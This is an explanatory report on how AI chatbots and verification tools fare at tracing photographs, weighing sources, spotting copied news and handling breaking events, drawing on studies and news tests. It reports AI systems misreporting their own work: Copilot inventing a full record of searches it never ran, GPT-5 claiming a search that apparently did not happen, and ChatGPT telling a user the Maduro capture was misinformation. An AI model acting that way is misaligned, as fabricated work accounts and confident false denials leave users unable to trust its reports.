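A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the detector recognizes only marks from participating tools. In October 2026 those were tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple due to follow. Suppose that half of AI images come from such tools and that the detector never misses a mark. A negative result then halves the odds that an image came from AI, so if they were four to one before the check, they are still two to one after it.

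### How widely these systems are in use

Watermarks have spread quickly. Google says more than 180 billion images and videos now carry its SynthID watermark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). Until October 2026, people could check for the watermark only through Gemini or OpenAI's website, unless Google had selected them as testers. Kohli then announced a public website that checks files from Google and its partners (*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026).

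More devices now support Content Credentials, though the count of web images suggests that few of the resulting records survive to publication. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, lists Google's Pixel 10 phone and a professional Sony video camera among the supporting products. It also mentions a programme that tests whether products follow the rules. TikTok joined the standard's steering committee in July, according to C2PA (2026).

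The standard is voluntary, but the Content Authenticity Initiative credits disclosure rules for AI-made content with speeding up its adoption during 2025. Such rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI tools, so they increase the number of labelled AI images more than the number of signed photographs.

### When a chatbot does the tracing

Somebody still has to search for the origin of most images, and many people now ask a chatbot to do it. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports how well this worked in a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers showed seven models ten photographs by photojournalists from major agencies and asked whether each was real, who took it, and where and when. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

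Only 14 of the 280 queries, or 5%, produced the correct location, date and photographer. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its identifications fully correct. The models were most accurate on location, then date, then photographer.

The models' errors came mainly from the way they searched. Except for GPT-5 on some occasions, they seemed to describe the picture in words and then search for those words, but many photographs fit the same description. One model mistook an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco for a shelled one in Ukraine because both pictures show a partly collapsed ceiling.

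Perplexity, an AI search engine, correctly identified a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia from a Spanish number plate, the buildings and the brown water, but it got none of the other nine photographs right. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gave too much weight to a T-shirt reading "Venice Beach" in the same picture and placed the flood in Venice. Most of the models also mistook the newly elected Pope Leo for one of his predecessors, and so gave the wrong date and photographer. The researchers suspect that the models had been trained on far more pictures of Pope Francis, in which case a strong prior outweighed what was in the photograph.

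Every model also called at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5's stated reasons for rejecting a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza were that a thorough reverse search had found no copy at any major outlet or agency, and that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press. The reasoning is sound, because the lack of a published copy is evidence against a photograph when publication would be likely. But the photograph had appeared in the press, so the search either was not thorough or never took place.

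Microsoft's Copilot went further and invented the whole search record. For a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, it listed a metadata check, three reverse image searches and a search of US copyright files, and concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. A verification system should therefore log the searches its software actually ran and never accept a model's description of them as the record.

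### Grok and the photographs from Gaza

The same weakness had public consequences in the summer of 2025, when newspapers around the world published photographs of hungry children in Gaza and X users asked Grok whether the pictures were real. One picture, by Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press, shows a girl in Gaza begging for food. Grok identified her as a Yazidi, a member of a religious minority in Iraq, fleeing the Islamic State group in August 2014.

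DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the picture to AP's archive with a reverse image search. The metadata listed the location as Gaza City and the date as 26 July 2025. The picture belonged to a set of 11 from a community kitchen, and another photograph in the set showed the same girl from a different angle, so a forger would have had to fake the whole set.

Grok's answers were detailed but had nothing of that kind to support them. In one reply, it dated the photograph to 10 August 2014. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) quotes another reply, which gave the date as 11 August and the photographer as Rodi Said of Reuters. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees that month, and one of those pictures shows a girl of similar age and features. Another Reuters photographer took a picture of a Yazidi girl who looks vaguely like the girl in Gaza. Dirga found no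 picture that matched. Grok most likely connected the photograph to well-known pictures of a similar scene and gave their origin as the origin of this one. A resemblance can suggest where to look, but a matching image is needed to show where a photograph came from.

Grok made the same kind of error with photographs of two more children, placing both in Yemen. It dated a photograph of Yazan Abu Ful, a malnourished two-year-old, to 2016 and located it in a Yemeni hospital, although AP's records show that the photographer took it at the family's home in Gaza City on 23 July 2025. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes the third case. An AFP photographer photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in Gaza City on 2 August, but Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen in 2018. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company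 Mistral, also placed the photograph in Yemen, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

Grok corrected itself on 28 July, answering that Hana's photograph was genuine and that no match from 2014 existed, but the next day it repeated the claim about the Yazidi girl. It also went back to its first answer about Mariam Dawwas a day after correcting it. Meanwhile, people used Grok's answers to accuse a French member of parliament of spreading disinformation for posting Mariam's photograph. Others cited the mistaken answers as evidence that reports of hunger in Gaza were exaggerated.

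*Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata for Media Relevance Assessment* (Peterka and Bohacek, 2025) cites research that found old or misplaced pictures in more than 40% of online misinformation with images, compared with about 30% for AI-generated media. A signed record of where and when a picture was taken would expose many of the old or misplaced ones, if the software reading it could tell whether the record fits the story.

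Peterka and Bohacek had six language models read news articles, along with the recorded place and date of each article's main image, and judge whether the place and date fitted the article. The records were simulated because the news sites did not yet use them. The models were right about places between 64% and 81% of the time, but about dates only 42% to 58% of the time. Since about half of the dates were meant to fit, guessing would do nearly as well. The answer key also had errors, which may partly explain the low scores. On five articles that the researchers used as a check, the people who supplied the correct details got the date right only 56% of the time.

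### Full Fact's tests and newer models

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published results in August 2026 from a trial on live claims. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

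Of the first 33, 27 concerned images or video. In 16 of these, models accepted something false as real, such as an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight or a scene from an Egyptian television series. In ten, they attached real footage to the wrong event, place or date. A model called genuine footage AI-generated only once, although every model in the Tow Center's test had made that mistake. This is probably because the Tow Center used only genuine photographs, while Full Fact mostly checks false claims. To judge how reliable a verdict of "real" is, a user needs both error rates from the same set of images, and neither test provides them.

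Several of the 33 entries name more than one model. The table shows how many entries name each.

| Model | Entries before publication |
|---|---|
| Grok | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

These are counts of mistakes, not error rates, and they compare the models fairly only if each one received much the same questions.

The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer channel rather than the consumer version of ChatGPT, and that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. The second objection is serious because a model that can't open a link can't examine the picture, which might explain why ChatGPT described an AI-generated image of a political rally as a car boot sale. But models that couldn't open the links should have abstained instead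 of answering.

Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. The objection is fair for the two older models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to the company's newest generation at the time. The retest is weak evidence because Full Fact's articles were already online for Gemini to find. All the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected their answers after Full Fact's article about it appeared. Models often cited Full Fact's articles when they changed an answer, so they were repeating a trace that people had already done. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated two of its mistakes.

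Newer models have improved at tracing images. In the Tow Center's test, GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search and gave addresses of pages that contained the photograph, which partly explains why it beat the older models. It did not do this consistently, and newer models are not always better at locating a photograph from visual clues. The investigative group Bellingcat tested this skill in August 2025 by asking 24 models to locate holiday photographs. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode came first and that GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high.

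None of these tests includes models released in the second half of 2026. Whichever model is used, a person can open and check a page that contains the same picture with a credit and a date. A location inferred from number plates and architecture is a lead, and the person using it still has to find the original picture.

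## Rating sources and counting independent ones

After tracing a claim, a checker often has several sources, and they may disagree. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's remarks on Islamist terrorism. A web search returned pages from the BBC and Mehr News Agency that took opposite sides. The checker then has to decide how much to trust each source and how many gathered their information independently. A language model that reads the same pages also gives some sources more weight than others, even if nobody has told it how to weigh them.

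### Which sources models favour

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured these weights in 13 open-weight models. They invented both the facts and the sources to keep plausibility from affecting the result. Each test shows the model two tables about a fictional person, building or product. The tables differ in one detail, and the model has to choose between two equally plausible versions of it. In one test, the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, while a table with no source gives 14 August 1987.

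The researchers ask each question twice, first with no sources on either table and then with the sources added. Their measure is the change in the model's answer:

source preference = P(A) with sources − P(A) without sources

P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the first table's answer. If adding the sources raises it from 0.50 to 0.70, the model favours the first table's source by 20 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference for one date over the other. Many models also favour a table because of its position, so every test runs in both orders. The results are averages over 7,440 pairs of tables.

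Every model favoured a table with a source over one without. Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals (named people and social media users). Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Age and gender had only a weak effect, with most models slightly favouring women and older people. The tests did not vary nationality.

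This order is reasonable for many facts, but part of it may come from the study's design. The government source was always an agency suited to the subject, such as a civil registry for a person's details, so the models may have been favouring the office that would hold the record rather than government sources in general. The order should also change with the topic. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

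Asking a model which source it trusts is a poor way to find out which one it will follow. The team asked the 13 models directly about 15 pairs of source types, giving 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the model stated the same preference it had shown in its behaviour, but significantly more strongly. In 38, it stated the opposite preference. The only two models that had favoured younger people over older ones when choosing between tables favoured older people when asked directly.

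Most models also chose an answer when they had no basis for one. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" and showed no sources, seven of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 3%.

### Repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues then set a government source, the type the models had favoured most, against social media users, the type they had favoured least. They added support for the social media answer in three ways.

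| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the same table | 33.9 |
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

In the first two arrangements, all the models switched to the social media answer. In the third, they kept the government's answer. Showing one user's table again adds no evidence, whereas a second user who had checked the fact separately would add some. Yet the models responded strongly to the repeated text and only weakly to the additional name. In most cases, a repeated table with no source outweighed a single table from a named source. People make a similar mistake, known as the illusory truth effect, when they judge a statement more accurate because they have seen it before.

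An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The researchers therefore retrained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, using an unchanged copy of it as the teacher. The teacher answered prompts in which nothing was repeated. The student learned to match those answers, both on the same prompts and on versions that showed one of the tables twice:

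loss = 0.2 × D(student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(student with repetition)

D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's, and training reduces the sum of the two terms. Reducing the larger term trains the student to ignore the repeated table, while reducing the smaller one preserves the student's original ranking of sources.

The training examples used newspapers and named people, while the test used government and social media sources. The retrained model also received an instruction to consider credibility. When an unsourced table appeared twice against a government source, the effect of the repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. The model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, which is 72.5% of its original size.

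This repair makes a model less sensitive to repetition but doesn't teach it to recognise independent reports. Every repeated table in the training data was a copy, so the training included no cases in which a second report deserved extra weight. The team tested the repair only on one small model, with tables and multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that in this setting, software could simply have deleted the duplicate table instead.

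### How much news is copied

Copies are harder to remove from real news. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) describes older programs that rated websites and claims together. A site earned trust by publishing true claims, and a claim counted as probably true if many trusted sites published it. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava pointed out in 2009 that this method fails when sites copy from one another, because one error can then look like a consensus.

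Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common such copying is. They took 200,000 English-language articles published between 2017 and 2019 and split the opening of each into overlapping runs of five words. They linked two articles from different outlets if at least 60% of all the runs in the pair appeared in both. By this test, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and would have left out the matching copies of many articles.

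The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets belong to one owner, which shares articles between them | 40 |
| Both outlets licensed the same article from elsewhere | 22 |
| Both outlets reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
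| False match | 27 |

The false matches came from standard text such as login pages. When the researchers removed such text first, 97% of the remaining links in the sample were correct, and the overall share of copied articles stayed at 18.9%. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts or each other's answers. They agreed every time on whether a pair was truly connected.

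A checker can often recognise an agency story from its credit line. Shared ownership is harder to spot, since two papers with different names and towns on their mastheads may print the same article, and the checker may need a company register to find their common owner.

### Whether LLM judges notice copies

Metales and colleagues also tested how copies affect LLM judges. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that no judge could know the answer, and attributed the reports to invented outlets. The judges were Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's phi4, both small enough to run locally, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four were more than a year old when the study appeared. The table shows the share of the false claims that each judge accepted.

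| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Accepting one of these claims can be reasonable. The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, and a reader would usually take one newspaper's word for where a stranger was born. But it is a mistake to accept the claims more often when one report becomes three copies, because a copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing. The two small models did worst by that standard, and a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either of them.

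Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to the note, but too strongly. Three reprints of one story provide as much evidence as the story alone, so the model's acceptance rate should have returned to about 0.64. Instead, it accepted none of the lies and none of the true claims about invented people. When the researchers allowed "Unsure" as an answer, it chose that for every claim with the note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim, so a mistaken note could keep it from accepting true news.

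In further tests, when all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%. Llama 3.2's acceptance therefore depended on the number of outlets, while phi4's also depended on repetition. A plain table listing the original source of each report lowered acceptance more than the note did for Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 42% and 49%, but had no significant effect on phi4. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance.

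With ten copies, Llama 3.2 accepted 44% of the lies and phi4 accepted 50%, both lower than with three. The researchers could not fully explain the drop. Because more copies don't always persuade a judge further, a system can't correct for copying by applying a fixed discount for each extra report.

### Removing copies before the judge sees them

A more dependable approach is to group the copies first and show the judge only the earliest report from each group. Metales and colleagues tried this on 15,084 real news articles, into which they had inserted true and false claims. Half of the true claims had only one original report. In two of the attacks, phi4 rewrote the report of each lie ten times, staying faithful to the original in one attack and adding invented names and figures in the other. In a third, two outlets agreed on the same lie but wrote their reports separately. The table gives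 the share of claims that each judge accepted.

| Kind of claim | phi4, every report shown | phi4, one report per group | Llama 3.2, every report shown | Llama 3.2, one report per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Copied lies | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Reworded lies | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Reworded lies with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
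| Lies agreed between two outlets | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When phi4 was given every report, it accepted a larger share of the copied lies than of the true claims. Removing copies reversed this, but also lowered the share of true claims it accepted by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, that share fell by ten points, or nearly a third, because copies had also been leading it to accept true claims.

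This drawback would be smaller if judges could abstain. When phi4 could answer "Unsure" in the earlier experiment, it did so for 68% of the lies when it had one report, but for only 4% when it had three copies. With the copies removed, judges that could abstain would leave many claims that rest on one report undecided until a second source appeared, instead of rejecting them.

The result for copied lies is partly circular, because the researchers used the same software to find those groups of copies. The results for reworded lies do not have this problem. Software that compares runs of words did not link any rewrite to its original, whether phi4, Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote it. The team therefore added a second test, which treats the later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, places, dates, figures and quotations are new.

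This second test caught 91% of phi4's plain rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from a shared source, because journalists usually add new names and figures. It also can't detect outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other, so removing copies makes almost no difference in the last row of the table.

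Small error rates add up when there are many copies. The word-run software catches 92% of lightly edited reprints, so if its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. A missed copy looks like a second source, so a rule that accepts any claim with two separate reports is easy to defeat. In the test on real articles, where the detectors missed fewer copies, such a rule accepted only 1% of copied lies but 99% of lies that two outlets had agreed on. It also rejected half of the true claims.

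Searching more collections of documents doesn't guarantee better evidence. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, combined sentences from Wikipedia, Google results and PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, after removing duplicates. On scientific claims, four of five models were more accurate with the combined evidence than with the best single collection. On political claims, all five did worse, with scores falling from 38–42% with Google alone to 29–32% with the combined evidence. Biswas and Uzuner's system also reports the model's confidence for each collection, so a user can see when the collections conflict.

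### When a source rating is really a judgment of content

Counting independent reports doesn't establish how reliable each source is. One shortcut is to ask a model to rate the outlet. The published version of *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models on 2,286 English-language news sites. Each model read the text of a site's homepage and labelled the site reliable or unreliable, without being given a definition of either word. The researchers compared these labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites against set criteria such as corrections policy and openness about ownership.

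The models labelled between 85% and 97% of NewsGuard's unreliable sites as unreliable. They were less accurate on the sites NewsGuard considers reliable, where GPT-4o mini labelled 32% as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick labelled 35%. They mislabelled right-leaning reliable sites more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training data rather than a partisan preference. Extremist language and misinformation may often occur together in that data, which would lead the models to mislabel ordinary right-leaning journalism that shares some of the vocabulary.

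To see what the ratings were based on, the researchers asked each model for keywords that explained its decision. Words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" often accompanied a verdict of unreliable, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often gave "local news" as a mark of reliability. Keywords that only summarised a site's content differed much less between the two groups. The researchers conclude that the models may rely on word associations rather than evidence about how an outlet works. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification.

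The keywords are only indirect evidence, because a model can produce a reasonable-sounding explanation that had no part in its decision. Another of the study's results suggests that much of a rating comes instead from what the model learned about the outlet in training, which may include the outlet's real reputation. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1) of 0.78 when it saw only a site's web address and 0.86 when it read the homepage. For GPT-4o mini, the scores were 0.77 and 0.79.

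The risk of double counting is greatest when the model has no information about an outlet beyond the page itself. If the model rates a site low because its articles sound implausible, and a verifier then uses that rating to discount the same articles, the verifier has counted the prior twice.

Loru and colleagues also compared software agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 non-experts. Both groups chose criteria from a list, read an Italian news site's homepage and up to two of its articles, and judged whether the site was reliable. The agents identified all the unreliable sites among the 27 they could open but struggled with the reliable ones, while the people's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents usually ranked openness about ownership among the three most important criteria, while the people often ranked it last. Neither group's procedure included lateral reading,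 which the professional fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study relied on.

### Media background checks

Schlichtkrull proposes giving the reader or the model a short written account of the outlet, which he calls a media background check, instead of a rating. It includes details such as the outlet's owners, funding, audience, known biases and failed fact-checks. Unlike a score, it makes statements that someone can verify. The human-written check for Natural News, a site that promotes conspiracy theories, describes the site as funded by advertising, while GPT-3.5's version describes it as funded mainly by sales of health supplements and other products. A reader who sees both can look into the difference.

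Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 human-written checks of media outlets from the volunteer-run website Media Bias/Fact Check and tested whether models could produce similar ones. A model first drafts a check of an outlet from memory. Software then runs seven standard web searches, extracts short answers from the results and has the model add them to the draft. GPT-3.5 reproduced 22.7% of the facts in the human-written checks without the searches and 26.1% with them. These figures are slightly low, because the scoring method gave the human-written checks only 84.1% when it compared them with themselves.

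Readers seemed to find even these incomplete checks useful. Eleven researchers in language technology answered questions from pairs of conflicting web pages and rated how hard it was to decide which page to trust, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). The average was 1.95 with a background check and 2.88 without one. They also compared answers that GPT-4 had written from a single page, with and without a check on the page's publisher. In 165 comparisons they preferred the answer written with the check, and in 26 they preferred the one written without it. Another 29 were ties.

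Those results concern what people found easy and what they preferred. Ge and colleagues measured accuracy, using claims for which a web search returned both supporting and opposing pages. The table covers the 287 claims for which human annotators confirmed the conflict, and the background information comes from Media Bias/Fact Check. The scores are macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, which gives equal weight to true and false claims. Without that weighting, a model could score well by rejecting every claim, because 82% of them were false.

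| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among the retrieved passages | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Model reads the passages together | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Same, after removing outlets with low credibility | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Same, after ranking passages partly by credibility score | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Same, with a background text beside each passage | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

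Giving the model the background text worked best but added less than three points. Ranking by credibility made every model worse. A single score loses most of what the text contains, and a highly rated outlet may have nothing relevant to the claim. Removing outlets outright had almost no effect, and it can discard the misleading page that the model needs in order to identify what it is refuting.

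Ge and colleagues also gave 20 of the claims to four researchers, who were right 49% of the time without background checks, 50% with human-written ones and 48% when the set included machine-written ones. The group was very small, but the result is a reason not to assume that easier decisions are more accurate.

Newer models are not much better at writing the checks. For *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) gathered 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets so that researchers could compare models on the same material. With these documents, eight models reproduced 25% to 30% of the facts in the human-written checks. GPT-5 mini was in the middle of that range but contradicted the human-written checks least often. The documents raised a model's score by about three points at most.

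A background check also needs trustworthy sources, which could themselves need checking. Schlichtkrull accepts that this regress has no natural end, so a check can only connect an unfamiliar outlet to sources the reader already trusts.

For many local newspapers, no such sources exist. Nichols and colleagues scored generated checks for 34 local outlets from 0 to 3 on how much they helped a reader judge credibility, and 71% scored 1 or less. One check included the statement that *The Jackson Sun* had no public record of failing a fact-check. That would count in the paper's favour only if fact-checkers had been examining its articles. A verification system should treat such an outlet's reliability as unknown (grade F in the Admiralty code) and look for a report from someone who gathered the information separately.

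## Checking a claim against what a model already believes

A language model can label a claim "true" or "false" without seeing any evidence, because it generates its answer by calculating which words are likely to follow the claim and the instructions. Facts it learned in training (its parametric knowledge) can influence the answer, as can the wording of the claim. For example, a model checking a forwarded message about roadworks on Mill Street is unlikely to have learned anything about those roadworks, but it has learned how council notices and hoaxes usually read, and it may label the message on that basis alone.

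### What the wording gives away

FEVER is a collection of about 185,000 claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia, each labelled supported, refuted or not enough information. To measure the effect of wording, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the labels from the claims alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the same label. The best system that also read the evidence was only about eight points more accurate.

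The wording predicted the labels because people often wrote the false claims by negating true sentences. In the part of FEVER used for testing, 90% of the uses of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 97% of the uses of "refused to". Since a third of those claims were refuted, seeing "did not" raised the odds of that label from 1:2 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 18. This is strong evidence about how people wrote the dataset, but we can learn very little from it about claims from anywhere else.

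BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so some of its success could have come from knowledge of the world. To check, the researchers trained a simpler classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, which suggests that this knowledge contributed little.

They then built a balanced test set in which the claim alone could not reveal the label. One original item paired the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers with a sentence saying he played for them for 13 seasons. The researchers added the opposite claim and an invented sentence saying he played only for the Giants. Matching each claim with each sentence gives four items, two supported and two refuted, so "did not" appears equally often under both labels. Three systems that had scored 81% to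 86% on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims scored 56% to 59% on the new set, where guessing would score 50%.

Some of that drop may have come from the systems' prior knowledge rather than the claims' wording, because a system that had learned about Johnson's career would also do badly on the sentence about the Giants. Either way, the systems were not basing their verdicts on the evidence provided. Giving more weight to training claims that paired a telltale phrase with an unusual label raised accuracy on the balanced set by about three points but lowered it on FEVER.

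Real-life claims have similar problems. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that on two collections of such claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, a model that saw only the claim did better than one that also saw the accompanying text. That text was not strictly evidence, so the result mainly shows that a model can score high on those collections without checking the claims.

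A shortcut can also become outdated. Schuster, Shah and colleagues mention the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to ever win a Wimbledon title, which was true until July 2019, when she won one. A verifier that reads her current Wikipedia page would change its answer, but one that relies on memory or on the word "failed" would not.

### Whether verifiers use the evidence they cite

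Modern verifiers usually cite the sentences that support their verdict. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested whether the verdict depends on those sentences. They gave each model a claim and a document, deleted the sentences it cited, and asked again, repeating this four times. A verifier that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone. The table shows how much of its original accuracy on FEVER each model kept after the deletions.

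| Verifier | Accuracy with the full document | Share kept after one deletion | Share kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary extra training | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to abstain | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The shares of correct verdicts after one deletion are hard to interpret, because a document often supports a claim in more than one place and the model may have relied on another supporting sentence. This explanation becomes weaker with each deletion. After four deletions, GPT-4o mini and the unmodified Llama model still gave a fair number of correct verdicts, though little was left in the document to base them on.

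The model with ordinary extra training had the highest initial accuracy of the six and was the least sensitive to the evidence. After the first deletion, it was still right on about 86% of all claims. Its training contained no cases where "not enough information" was the correct answer, so it had no reason to learn to abstain. But it also chose correctly between "supported" and "refuted" far more often than it would have by guessing.

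The last row shows a remedy. Deng and colleagues trained the model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and the correct label, and once with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the answer. Accuracy on FEVER fell very little. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, it was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary training. Some of the lost correct verdicts were presumably guesses from memory, and whether losing them is a drawback depends on whether the user wants a correct label or a label that someone can check.

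### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

At about 2 a.m. local time on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife. President Trump announced the capture a few hours later, and the US attorney general wrote that the couple would face charges in New York. The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) shows the plane carrying Maduro landing in New York state that day.

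A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, a reporter asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* gives the answers, all from free default versions:

- ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said that Maduro was still in power and that the user had probably mixed up real events. It blamed sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people confusing sanctions or criminal charges with military action.
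- Perplexity replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". It added that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.
- Gemini confirmed the attack, gave the arguments of both governments and cited 15 sources.
- Claude first said that this had not happened as of January 2025, which it gave as its knowledge cutoff. It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events with links.

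The two wrong answers could have three separate causes. The first is the training cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data. WIRED called the errors "expected behavior" because the cutoff for ChatGPT's 5.1 model was September 2024. But Claude and Gemini also had cutoffs long before the raid. The cutoff explains why no model could have given the news from memory, but not why two of the chatbots gave it anyway.

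The second cause is that the chatbot did not search the web. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concludes that the chatbot had failed to search the first time. Searching costs money and takes time, so these services use automated routing to decide which questions need it, and the companies do not publish the rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus got correct answers only a couple of hours after WIRED's test. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, he suspects that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand, which outsiders can't confirm.

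Perplexity told WIRED that its system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model. The company did not say what triggered the classification. If the trigger was how unlikely the question sounded, a low prior reduced the checking as well as influencing the answer.

The third cause is using a low prior to dismiss reports. Even without searching, ChatGPT could have said that its information ended in September 2024, but it treated the lack of any record in its training data as evidence that nothing had happened. Data that end in 2024 contain no record of a raid in 2026 whether or not the raid took place, so the missing record has a likelihood ratio of 1. An empty search of that morning's news would have been strong evidence against the raid, because every major outlet would have covered it.

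The user's question was itself some evidence that the capture had happened. Suppose the chance of such a capture on a given day was 1 in 10,000, and a real capture makes people 1,000 times as likely to ask why it happened. The question then raises the probability to about 0.09, which is too low to accept the claim but far too high to deny it without a search. ChatGPT's explanation also gave the user a reason to discount any later report as more misinformation, much as the ruler who doubted ice came to discount the traveller's reports.

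The picture PolitiFact traced was one of many fakes people shared that week. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, found many more that were AI-generated or manipulated. Fakes like these are weak evidence that the capture didn't happen, since a real capture gives people a reason to make them.

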